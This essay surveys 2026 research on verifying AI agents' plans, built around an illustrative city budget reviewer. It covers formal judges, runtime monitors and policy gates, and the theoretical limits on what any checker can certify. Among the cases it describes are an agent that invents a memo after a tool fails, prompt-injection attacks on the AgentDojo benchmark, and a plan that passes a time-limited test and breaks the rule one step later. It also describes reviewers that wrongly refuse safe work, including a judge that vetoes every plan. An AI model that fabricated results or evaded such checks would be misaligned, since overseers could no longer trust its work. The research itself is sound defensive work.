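*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for a system in which a language model answers small questions about an agent's conduct and a logic solver works out the verdict. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues mainly tested it on records of agents' past actions, though a reviewer could apply the same method to a plan.

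In their introductory example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars. If the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a 450-dollar flight that lands on 16 March and a 300-dollar hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge then works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into facts to look up: whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
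2. Ordinary software reads whatever it can from the booking records. The language model supplies the remaining facts, and for each one it receives only the relevant part of the record.
3. The language model writes the rules in Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney used for their agent framework. The total cost must not exceed the budget and, if there is a flight, check-in must not be earlier than arrival.
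4. The solver applies the rules to the facts. The trip costs 750 dollars, so the budget rule holds. Check-in is a day before arrival, so the date rule fails, and the verdict is "unsafe".

The verdict is right, but the date rule is looser than the user's request. A hotel stay that started on 18 March would satisfy the rule but leave the traveller without a room for two nights. The solver can't detect this because it receives the rule, not the request.

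The main experiment used three benchmarks and seven agent models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and four sizes of Qwen-2.5. Claude 4.5 Opus was the judge, either giving a verdict directly or working within FormalJudge. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven agents.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Direct verdict (per cent) | FormalJudge (per cent) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
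| Agent-SafetyBench | Harmful use of tools | 53–72 | 72–84 | 16 points |
| VitaBench | Meeting a user's requirements for deliveries, shops and travel | 59–74 | 64–82 | 9 points |
| Deceivers | Inventing results after a tool fails | 61–71 | 90–97 | 28 points |

In one run from the deception benchmark, the agent had to summarise a confidential briefing on media ethics. The software for reading the file failed, but the agent still wrote a fluent memo about three ethical dilemmas. A judge that gave a direct verdict and one that reasoned step by step both classified the agent as honest. FormalJudge checked whether a tool had failed, whether the agent had produced a substantial answer, and whether it had told the user about the problem. The answers were yes, yes and no, which its rules define as deception.

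Zhou and colleagues also used this benchmark to test weak judges against strong agents. They paired Qwen judges of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters with agents of the same four sizes, and tested each pair on 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs. Ordinary AI judges scored 78 to 85 per cent on the smallest agents but 62 to 71 per cent on the largest. FormalJudge stayed between 91 and 96 per cent, and even with the smallest judge it scored above 90 per cent on the largest agents.

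This is the best evidence that small questions can make up for a weak judge, but it comes from a favourable case. For the deception benchmark, the designers wrote 15 questions and the rules for combining the answers in advance. They created the deceptive runs by making the agents' tools fail or return irrelevant material, so questions about tools and files were bound to be informative. An agent that lied while its tools worked properly might require quite different questions.

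Zhou and colleagues credit much of the gain to formal logic. They point out that a judge that wrote its own checks in Python scored only 70 to 80 per cent on the same benchmark. But Python can combine three yes-or-no answers as reliably as Dafny can. The Python judge also had only three general hints about what to check, whereas FormalJudge had the full set of questions and rules. The quality of the questions may therefore explain more of the difference than formal logic does.

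The weakest result was 64 per cent, for the largest Qwen agent on VitaBench, only five points above a direct verdict. Many of that benchmark's requirements are implicit, which probably makes good questions harder to write. Zhou and colleagues report that the remaining errors arose mainly in choosing the questions and reading the facts. The language model reads the agent's words to decide, for example, whether the agent admitted a problem, so a persuasive agent still has some influence.

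The accuracy figures also depend on labels that came largely from AI. According to the main text, a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus decided the labels, and Claude 4.5 Opus was also the judge in the main experiment. According to an appendix, the labels for the deception benchmark instead came from how the researchers had set up each run, which makes them less open to the objection that AI models were agreeing with one another.

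When FormalJudge refuses a plan, it identifies the rule that failed, so the proposer can correct the plan. When Claude 4.5 Opus received this feedback as an agent, its safety score on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent over three rounds. The smallest Qwen model improved only from 30.8 to 49.4 per cent. This feedback makes false refusals less of a problem, but it also gives the proposer the exact conditions it has to meet, including any that are as loose as the date rule.

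### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Correct answers to every small question may not add up to a correct conclusion. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a separate check for each level of a task, much as engineers test components, then assemblies, then the finished product. One check compares each step's result with that step's requirements, another compares the combined results with the plan, and the last compares the final answer with the original request. A failed check identifies which level the agent should redo. Simple mechanical checks come first, and an AI judge examines only what passes them.

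One of their test questions asked for the son of an Italian navigator who explored a continent's east coast for England. The continent was the one where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then it picked the wrong navigator, and that mistake led it to James Cook. Each result was a name of the right type that appeared in the source texts, so each step passed its check. A check on the combined results could have stopped the agent, because one step had produced a person where the next one needed a region.

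Afoud and Wu had not yet built that check. With mechanical checks and no plan, their agent answered correctly in 8 of 10 runs. When it also had to break each question into steps, it succeeded in 1 of 10. The steps shared a small budget of actions, and an early mistake spoiled every later step. Agents without checks never answered correctly, but the checked agents also had a safeguard against repeating the same action, which may account for much of that difference. The safeguard can't explain why breaking up the questions did harm, because both checked agents had it. The ten runs covered only five questions, and the model had just 8 billion parameters.

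In another version, an AI judge reviewed the agent's plans and rejected all five. It typically objected that a plan did not guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same thing. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so the agent could not satisfy the judge. A reviewer that could veto plans on such grounds would block all of them.

### Checking the evidence but not the reasoning

Some requirements are hard to break into questions with definite answers. The programmer Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear "in a prominent fashion" on every relevant form. He lets an AI agent judge whether a program meets such a requirement, but the agent must write an evidence file that lists the inputs it relied on and explains its reasoning. An automatic test then checks that the file exists and that its inputs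 are accurate. The test also requires certain inputs, such as any code the programmers have linked to the requirement, but it does not assess the explanation.

If an input changes, the test fails and the agent has to reconsider its conclusion. Other agents can also review old explanations and may notice what the first agent missed, which is why Matsakis calls the method a ratchet.

In the city, the budget system might claim that departments will still handle urgent payments sensibly under the new procedure. Its evidence file could list three years of payment records and the reports of the last two drills. The reviewer could veto the proposal if a record was missing or differed from the bank's copy, but not because the conclusion was unconvincing. The safeguard is modest, since a proposer can draw a bad conclusion from accurate records. It suits reversible changes best, because a later reviewer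 may find the mistake only after the money has gone.

### Who divides the proposal

A proposer that chooses the questions can leave out those that might expose problems with its proposal. The budget system might offer 40 questions about the speed and accuracy of automated approval and none about the mistakes that the finance official used to catch. Every answer could be correct without showing that the reform is safe. When Alice divides her count of primes, the judge can confirm that nothing is missing because the two halves must add up to the total. The city has no similar way to confirm that the questions cover every part of safety, so somebody has to judge whether they do, which is itself a large question.

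Letting the reviewer choose the questions leaves the hardest task to the weaker system. People can instead write the questions in advance, as they did for FormalJudge's deception test, but they may miss the same things they miss when writing any other list of criteria. A mixture seems more promising. The city could fix a few main questions, including who will catch the mistakes the official used to catch, and let the proposer divide each one further. A competing AI system could then add a limited number of questions, which the proposer would have to answer. This would make omissions less likely, although the competitor could also use its questions to delay a good proposal.

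### Proposals that work only as a whole

Breaking up a sound proposal can also make it look bad. Suppose the budget system proposes automatic approval together with daily audits of a sample of payments and a lower spending limit for the first year. Automatic approval alone would be too risky, and the audits alone would add cost without saving time. A reviewer that considered each part separately would refuse automatic approval and see no reason for the audits, even if the whole package was safer and faster than the current process.

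The city can avoid some of these refusals by requiring the budget system to break down only its claim that the proposal is safe. The system need not break down its case for the benefits, because a reviewer with a veto doesn't have to decide whether a plan is worth adopting. That helps with the audits, but the risk of automatic approval still depends on them. The breakdown therefore needs a question about how the audits affect automatic approval, such as whether the software stops approving payments if an audit is more than a day late. The reviewer can test that on a copy of the software.

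Other connections are harder to test. If a plan is safe only because twelve departments will all cooperate, the argument for it is as unstable as a chain of twelve steps, and prover-estimator debate may reject it even if every department will cooperate. Rejecting it may be sensible, since the plan fails if any one department changes its mind. But the same rule would reject a plan whose twelve parts were all certain to work, if the proposer could not find a more robust argument for it. Over time, proposers would learn to favour plans that divide easily, such as a trial in one department, over reforms that make sense only when the whole city adopts them at once.

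## What no checkable rule can decide

Some requirements have no complete test, however skilled the people who draft them. A city might require its budget system never to approve a transfer above 50,000 euros, to keep residents' bank details out of its public reports, and to eventually pay every valid invoice. Computer scientists have proved that a reviewer, however capable, can establish much less about some of these requirements than about others, even though all three are easy to state and look equally suitable as criteria.

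### What a monitor can stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analysed monitors, programs that watch another program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as does most software that controls access to files. Because a monitor has no information about the program's future steps, it can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can put it right. Such rules, called safety properties, have the form "X never happens". One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor records whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stops the program before its next message.

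A rule that something must eventually happen can't be shown to be broken at any particular step. If the budget system has left an invoice unpaid for a year, it could still pay tomorrow, so the monitor never has grounds to intervene. Halting the system wouldn't get the supplier paid either. Similarly, when a customer has paid a seller, a monitor can prevent the seller's software from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the software deliver.

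A deadline, such as 30 days for each invoice, makes violations visible, because an unpaid invoice breaks the rule on day 31. But the monitor still can't prevent the violation, because halting the software does not stop the clock. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps is enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps. Under such a limit, the city would comply with the rule if its software were halted, but would still owe the supplier money. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later refined the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

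Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds a similar limit for gates that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls. A gate can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient by keeping running totals, but it can't enforce a rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. Nobody can retract a payment, and blocking it would also stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation afterward. The city could instead require the confirmation before the payment, which a gate can enforce.

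Leaks are harder still, because a single run doesn't show whether one has occurred. Suppose a public report gives Tuesday as a resident's payment day. That reveals nothing about the resident's bank if the system always pays on Tuesdays, but it does if the system would have paid a customer of another bank on Wednesday. A monitor has access only to the run that took place. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which may also stop harmless runs. Tether enforced such a rule when it treated every secret file that a command opened as if the command had used it.

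*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares inspecting a program before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, and rewriting it. An inspector must reach a verdict in finite time. It can determine whether a program finishes within 100 steps, but not whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. If it accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps, it rejects a harmless one that needs 101. A monitor can enforce some rules that no inspector can decide, such as a ban on overwriting the part of a disk that starts the computer, because it only has to stop the program when it is about to break the rule.

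Rewriting can prevent leaks that neither of the other methods can. In one example, untrusted programs may list the contents of a folder but must not be able to detect a secret file in it. No method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour depends on that file. A rewriter doesn't need to, because it can change every program so that the listing omits the file. This stops programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect those that would have ignored it.

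A reviewer that can only veto can't rewrite a proposal. But the city could get much the same protection by giving the budget system a copy of the city's records without the bank details. The reviewer would then only have to check which records the system can open.

### Solve this puzzle, then break the rule

A reviewer that must decide before a plan runs has to rely on evidence about the plan. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such evidence can establish when the plans are computer programs. A checkable rulebook is a finite set of rules together with a checking program that always finishes. The rulebook R covers a plan p when some certificate c passes the check:

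V(R, p, c) = 1 for at least one c.

The checking program, V, can test any one certificate in finite time, but the search for a valid one may go on forever. The reviewer has one rulebook for plans it may permit and another for plans it must forbid. Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks together can cover every plan without a mistake.

The forbidding rulebook can be complete for the rule against transfers above 50,000 euros. If a plan makes a forbidden transfer at step 7,312, the step number is the certificate, and the checker confirms it by simulating the plan up to that step.

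The permitting rulebook can't be complete, because some safe plans have no certificate. Suppose a plan runs a program M in private and transfers 60,000 euros if M ever stops. The plan is safe exactly when M never stops. If every safe plan had a certificate, we could find out whether any M stops by running it while searching for a certificate. Either M would stop or the search would find a certificate. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program.

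Even a short, readable plan can raise this difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a plan goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, and makes the forbidden transfer if it reaches a number that is not such a sum. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test of practical length will show the plan making the transfer. But a certificate of the plan's safety would prove the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

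A new proof can allow a reviewer to accept such a plan. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a program can test one whole number at a time, so it yields a plan of the same kind. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof has around 17 million lines of Lean, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library verified it. A reviewer that had to refuse the corresponding plan in October could now accept it with the same proof checker. A more capable proposer can therefore reduce false refusals by finding more proofs, but Turing's result means that some safe plans will always lack a proof.

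### Secrets and promises

Neither rulebook can be complete for confidentiality. Pérez-Acle reduces the secret to a single digit, 0 or 1, and counts a plan as compliant if it publishes the same thing in both cases. A plan that publishes the secret digit only if M stops is compliant exactly when M never stops, so some compliant plans have no certificate.

A plan could publish a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but wait for M to stop before publishing a 0 if the secret is 1. If M never stops, the report contains a 0 when the secret is 0 and stays empty when the secret is 1, so the plan leaks. Some leaks therefore have no certificate either, because no one can always tell a report that will stay empty from one that is late.

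The promise to pay every valid invoice has the same problem. Suppose a plan handles invoice n by running M for n steps, then paying if M is still running and hanging if M has stopped. The plan pays every invoice exactly when M never stops, so it may be impossible to certify that it complies. A plan that instead pays each invoice only after M stops breaks the promise exactly when M never stops, so its violation may be impossible to certify.

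Pérez-Acle traces these failures to one condition. Evidence can confirm every plan of a given kind only if each such plan produces a finite record of visible behaviour that proves it is of that kind, whatever it does later. The practical advice is to require something a plan visibly does. For example, the city could require payment software to file its spending limits with the auditor before its first payment. One run up to the filing would prove compliance. But this requirement is weaker than the one the city cares about, since filing a limit of 50,000 euros doesn't prevent a later transfer of 60,000.

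### The safe plan that a rulebook leaves out

A rulebook is sound if it never certifies a plan that breaks the rule. For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe plan that the rulebook can't certify. The plan searches for a certificate of its own safety and makes the forbidden transfer if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the plan would find it and break the rule. The search therefore never ends, and the plan never makes the transfer.

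The plan consists of the rulebook's checking program and a short wrapper, so a checker of n bits omits a safe plan of about n bits. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the wrapper took up fewer than 950 characters. The city could add a rule that admits this plan, but the longer rulebook would omit another plan built the same way. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe plans. However, the number of omitted plans is a poor measure of what the city loses. The city loses nothing when the reviewer refuses the plan described here, because that plan only uses up computing time.

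### What a time limit buys

If a plan may run for at most T steps, the reviewer can check it by running it for T steps in a sandbox. For the requirement about a secret digit, the reviewer runs the plan twice and compares what each run publishes. A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, but it also changes them, because a plan that would first break a requirement at step T + 1 now passes.

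The reviewer can't always save time by reading the plan instead of running it. Suppose a plan runs the reviewer's checking program on itself, then makes the forbidden transfer if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives early enough for the plan to act on it is wrong. A checker that is right about every plan must therefore take about as long to check this one as it would take to run it. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers at eight time limits, each against a plan written to defeat it. Only the checker that simulated all T steps was right. The other seven, including one that simulated half the steps, were wrong every time.

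Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a reviewer could run any plan until it repeats an earlier state. But a plan with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, which would take about 40 trillion years to go through at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about such plans needs at least roughly as much memory as the plans do. This rules out a weak reviewer that must judge every plan correctly, but the result doesn't apply to one that may refuse a plan because it is unsure.

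### A list that is good enough

The city doesn't need a correct verdict on every conceivable plan. It needs the reviewer to admit the plans that the city depends on and to refuse the forbidden ones. Let O be the plans that the reviewer is obliged to admit, P all the plans that obey the rule, and A the plans on the reviewer's list. The list meets both demands if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. Pérez-Acle proves that a reviewer can do this job exactly when a machine can check some list of this kind. If the reviewer must always answer, a program must be able to decide whether any given plan is on the list. If the reviewer may keep a plan waiting, it is enough for every plan on the list to have a certificate.

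The simplest example is a list of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise them by their form, and none of them can break any of the three rules. Existing systems use richer lists. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs accepts those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Pérez-Acle also counts proof-carrying code as such a list.

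No such list can include every safe plan, and a crude one can leave out many. Pérez-Acle measured this on programs with three to five internal states, which are small enough to classify exactly. A list of programs that contain no forbidden operation included 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. The other safe programs contained a forbidden operation but would never reach it. For confidentiality, a list of programs that never publish anything included 35.3 per cent of the compliant programs with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five.

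### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of eleven different lengths and ran each for a limited number of steps to find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Of these, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

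Longer tests did not remove the errors for confidentiality. From 64 steps onward, the test still rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors that remained at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. In every case the program published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but faster for one than for the other. Whenever the test stopped, the program had published more of the sequence for one value, and the test counted the difference as a leak.

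A proposer doesn't submit random programs, and Pérez-Acle warns that the figures don't estimate how deployed agents behave. A capable budget system may well find a plan that passes a time-limited test of 128 steps and makes its forbidden transfer at step 129. Searching harder would not get a forbidden plan past a sound rulebook that demands certificates, because no valid certificate exists for such a plan. Even against a capable proposer, that rulebook risks only false refusals, provided that the rule itself is right.

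### Whether an attached proof avoids the limit

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that a fixed verifier must fail on cases that are complex enough, and that attaching a proof to each case avoids the problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about a million bits long.

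Hasan's theorem shows that a sound proof system can't prove any statement of the form "case x complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n" once n is large enough. Suppose it could prove one for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first that proves such a statement, and print the x it mentions. That program needs a fixed number of bits for the search and about 20 more to write down 1,000,000. It would therefore describe x in fewer than 1,000,000 bits, which contradicts the statement that x's complexity is greater than 1,000,000.

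The argument is valid, but the obstacle is proving that x is complex, and a reviewer only needs a proof that x complies. Suppose the budget system submits a file of a million payments whose amounts look random, and the policy is that no payment may exceed 50,000 euros. The file may be extremely complex, but a program can still check it line by line, and the record of that check is a proof of compliance. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the complex compliant cases is therefore false for a policy like this. Some policies do have compliant cases that nobody can certify, but this follows from Turing's result rather than from the theorem about complexity.

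Attaching proofs does not avoid that limit either. Hasan defines a verifier as a program that receives a statement and a proof and checks whether the proof is valid. An attached proof spares the reviewer the search for one, but if the system contains no proof that a case complies, the proposer has nothing to attach. The city could adopt a stronger proof system, but that system would have gaps of its own.

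### AI systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies similar reasoning to general AI systems. It starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no procedure can decide, for every program, a question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The paper accepts that a verifier could in principle check one fixed system on finite hardware, though this might take hopelessly long. It reports that Melo and colleagues (2025) see restricting AI to finite systems that are certain to halt as a way around this limit.

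Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one version of a system may not cover the next. If the system can rewrite itself, no procedure can determine in every case whether a safe version will produce another safe one. Gumbau Mezquita also rejects adding a supervisor, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI system would have to be equally general and would itself need an audit.

That objection holds for a supervisor that must work out the answer itself. If the AI system must instead supply a proof that its next version is safe, the supervisor can be a proof checker, which isn't a general AI system and doesn't rewrite itself. The checker would reject some safe changes, including any that the AI system failed to prove safe. The theorem rules out a checker that accepts all safe changes and no others, but it allows one that accepts only safe changes, if someone can specify what counts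 as safe.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A reviewer can get around all of these impossibility results by refusing any plan that comes without a proof, which gives proposers a reason to write plans in forms that make proofs easy. Schneider notes that for some policies a compiler can produce the proof automatically, if the programmer uses a suitable language.

Often a small change makes a plan provable. Suppose the budget system's payment routine repeats a forecast until the departments' budgets balance and only then pays an invoice. The reviewer can't tell whether the routine will ever pay. If the proposer adds a rule that the invoice goes to a finance official after 1,000 repetitions, it is easy to prove that no invoice gets stuck in the loop. Even the Goldbach plan becomes provable if the programmer inserts a check, just before the transfer, that blocks any amount above 50,000 euros.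 The plan is then safe whether or not the conjecture is true, and the proof can ignore the rest of the program.

For other requirements, there is no such comparison to insert. Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. No exact test can determine whether a message contains personal information, so the gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes. For any given miss rate, there is a limit to how far any combination of filters using the same information can reduce false refusals, although a judge with more information can sometimes do better. The gate can always guarantee few misses by blocking everything. Ray also shows that error rates measured without the gate may not hold once it is in place, because the agent may propose something different after an action is blocked.

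A reviewer that demands proofs can refuse safe plans, and the theorems don't show how often this would happen. The safe plans a rulebook omits are infinite in number, but they could all be contrived, so that the reviewer never refuses anything useful, or they could include most of the reforms a city would want. The actual rate of false refusals depends on which plans the proposer submits and how many of them it can rewrite in a provable form.

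## How much of written policy the checks cover, and what they wrongly refuse

It takes measurement to find out how many of a city's own rules a machine could check and how often the checks would block good work, because neither follows from worst-case theorems. Most measurements so far date from 2026 and concern AI agents that write software, serve airline and shop customers, or manage a bank account.

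### What people write in their instructions

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for AI coding agents. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected these files from 64 popular projects and split them into 2,116 statements. About a third only described the project. The other 1,361 were policies, which required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. The researchers sorted the policies by what a checker would have to examine.

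| What the policy concerns | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17 per cent | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38 per cent | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| A single event, such as a command | 29 per cent | Never send changes straight to the main copy of the code |
| A history of events | 16 per cent | Run all the tests before recording a change |

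The last two groups contain 607 policies, or 45 per cent of the total. An operating system could enforce these, because every command, file access and network connection passes through it. Policies about file contents, which other programs can inspect, bring the number that leave some trace in the system to 1,127.

Only 26.4 per cent of those 1,127 policies name every command and file they refer to. That is about 298 policies, or 22 per cent of the original 1,361. Another 64.2 per cent depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs "all the tests". The remaining 9.4 per cent depend on the current task, such as a ban on some change "without approval". Policies that need a history of events are the least complete. About 5 per cent of them are usable as written, compared with 42 per cent of policies about file contents. So only about 80 of the 607 policies an operating system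 could enforce need no interpretation first, which is 6 per cent of the original 1,361.

A missing detail is easier to fix than a missing test. Once somebody records which command runs the tests, a machine can check the rule indefinitely. A city can't enforce "no unusual payments without approval" until it defines "unusual" and names the approver, but after that a simple program can enforce it. So a reviewer could enforce roughly 22 per cent of policies with no preparation, while 83 per cent is closer to the limit with a great deal of preparation. Neither figure measures the share of harms prevented, because a policy about declaring variables counts as much as one about deleting customers' data.

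AI agents extracted the statements and assigned the labels. A script then checked that the extracts matched the files and left nothing out, other AI agents cross-checked the results, and people reviewed 100 of the statements and confirmed every label. That result is still compatible with errors in about 3 per cent of all the labels. People also tend to accept a label they are shown more readily than they would choose it themselves.

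A bigger doubt is whether software projects resemble other organisations. Coding agents work through commands and files, and a computer records whether a test passed. The sample also favoured recent projects about AI agents, whose developers are used to writing for machines. A city's finance rules refer to urgent payments and good reasons, so a smaller share of them would probably be checkable. However, the sample could understate the checkable share of software projects' rules, since developers may leave the easiest ones out of these files because ordinary software already enforces them.

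Some of the policies about reasoning and style might still be reduced to a narrow yes-or-no question. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine for an agent that must email Alice a summary of a document. Ordinary code checks that the agent sends one email, to the right address. A language model then judges whether the email faithfully summarises the document, seeing only those two texts and answering yes or no. If a malicious document tricks the model into answering yes, the email can still go only to Alice. The model can therefore only block emails that have passed the code's checks.

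### Rules that compile and rules that work

Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent translate all 607 enforceable policies into the formal language of their system, ActPlane. The software accepted the agent's rules for every policy, and each translation cost less than three cents. Acceptance shows only that a rule is well formed, so this result does not establish whether the rules stop the right actions.

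To test that, the researchers took 38 of the policies and had a second AI agent write the rules. For each policy, they then replayed five recordings of a coding agent at work. The agent obeyed the policy in two of them and broke it in three. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 recordings in which the agent obeyed (24 per cent) and failed to correct 28 of the 114 violations (25 per cent). Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions.

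If a city's reviewer had the same error rates on the 1,000 proposals in the earlier illustration, 40 of which were harmful, it would miss about 10 harmful proposals and refuse about 227 harmless ones. In practice it would probably refuse fewer harmless proposals, because the researchers chose permitted actions that came close to breaking a rule.

A language model that used its own judgement to allow or block each tool call did worse than ActPlane in the same test. It failed to correct 70 violations and wrongly intervened in 28 recordings where the agent had obeyed the rules. But the model saw only the tool calls, whereas ActPlane also monitored what happened inside any script the agent ran, so the gap reflects both fixed rules and better information. Sistla and colleagues' comparison of Tether with Auto Mode mixed the same two effects.

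ActPlane corrected 26 of the 28 failures after the translating agent saw the evidence from them and revised its rules once. The researchers reran only those 28 recordings, so the result doesn't show whether the revised rules would also have blocked more permitted work.

### From a policy document to a gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, start from the policy document that a company gives its customer-service agents. Their system, NOMOS, turns the document into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call:

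1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should govern. It does this five times.
3. A program examines each candidate rule for faults that would stop it from working, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. NOMOS keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced, and stores each with the sentence it came from.

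No language model takes part once the gate is running. The gate compares each call with facts it has gathered from the tools' results and the customer's own messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so the agent can't get a payment through by saying that the customer approved it.

Step 3 was essential. Of the 79 candidate rules for an airline, 36.7 per cent had structural defects: they named real tools but could not work as intended. For an online shop, the figure was 13.2 per cent of 53 candidates. The shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login, so the agent could never have helped anyone. NOMOS removed the two lookup tools from the rule and kept the rest.

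When the researchers also switched off all the checks on a separate batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function. Candidates from a more capable model that read the policy still had two of the same kinds of defect.

A rule can pass these checks and still reverse the meaning of its clause. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule that banned requesting payment when the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

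According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems typically have a language model translate written policy into formal rules, and nobody validates the output. The rules should agree with the policy document on every decision, but nobody can check this directly because the document is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two translation failures: a requirement may have no rule, or a rule may not match its requirement. To find mismatches, its pipeline has a model describe each rule in ordinary words without seeing the original sentence, then compares the description with that sentence. This can expose a reversed rule like the telephone company's, but it can't determine what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean.

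### Violations stopped and clauses missed

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with simulated customers and an agent running on Gemma, an open model with 26 billion parameters. The gate cut the share of the agent's changes to the airline's records that broke the policy from 66.3 per cent (234 of 353) to 2.6 per cent (3 of 116). For the shop, the share fell from 30.8 per cent (188 of 611) to 6.9 per cent (40 of 582). The researchers counted violations with separate, hand-written sets of 16 and 11 rules, so that the gate was not judged by its own rules.

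With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed 47.6 per cent of its tasks, up from 39.2 per cent. The improvement could be due to chance on single attempts, but it was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed on two, three or four attempts at the same task. A forbidden change usually made the airline task fail, so refusing it gave the agent another chance to get the task right. The shop's completion rate went from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent, which is no detectable change.

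The gate's rules came from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. If a clause appears in neither the gate's rules nor the hand-written ones, nobody enforces it or counts its violations. In an audit, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a second opinion on 160 of the changes, and the researchers checked its objections against the records. They found two kinds of violation at the shop that their hand-written rules had missed: refunds sent to the wrong card, and items exchanged for themselves. When they added rules for these, the shop's violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. Claude also objected to 14 other changes under clauses that the hand-written rules still leave out.

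The count can miss false refusals for the same reason. The airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them upgrade the cabin on those flights. NOMOS's rule blocks both. The hand-written rules contain the same misreading, so all of these refusals matched them.

In recordings of runs that succeeded without the gate, the researchers found 109 calls that it would have refused. At least four were upgrades that the policy permits. Another 48 depend on how to read the requirement that customers confirm each change. Those refusals would be right if one "yes" covers only the next change, but wrong if it covers several changes that the agent announced together, which would bring the number of false refusals to at least 52.

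### The price in useful work

Airline violations tend to ruin the task anyway, so blocking them prevents few successful runs. Yu and colleagues measured how a gate affects ordinary work using the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. They ran 16 ordinary tasks three times each without attacks. The agent completed 79.2 per cent of the runs with no defence, 70.8 per cent with NOMOS and 62.5 per cent with a rival system called Progent. When the researchers added attacks, the attacks succeeded in 46.5 per cent of runs with no defence, 5.6 per cent with Progent and none with NOMOS.

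*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes new rules for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task needs, and the system blocks everything else. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver then determines whether each change narrows or widens the permissions, and by default only changes that widen them need approval. In the paper's tests, 6 per cent of changes widened permissions. The paper reports that the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while the agent stayed about as useful as before.

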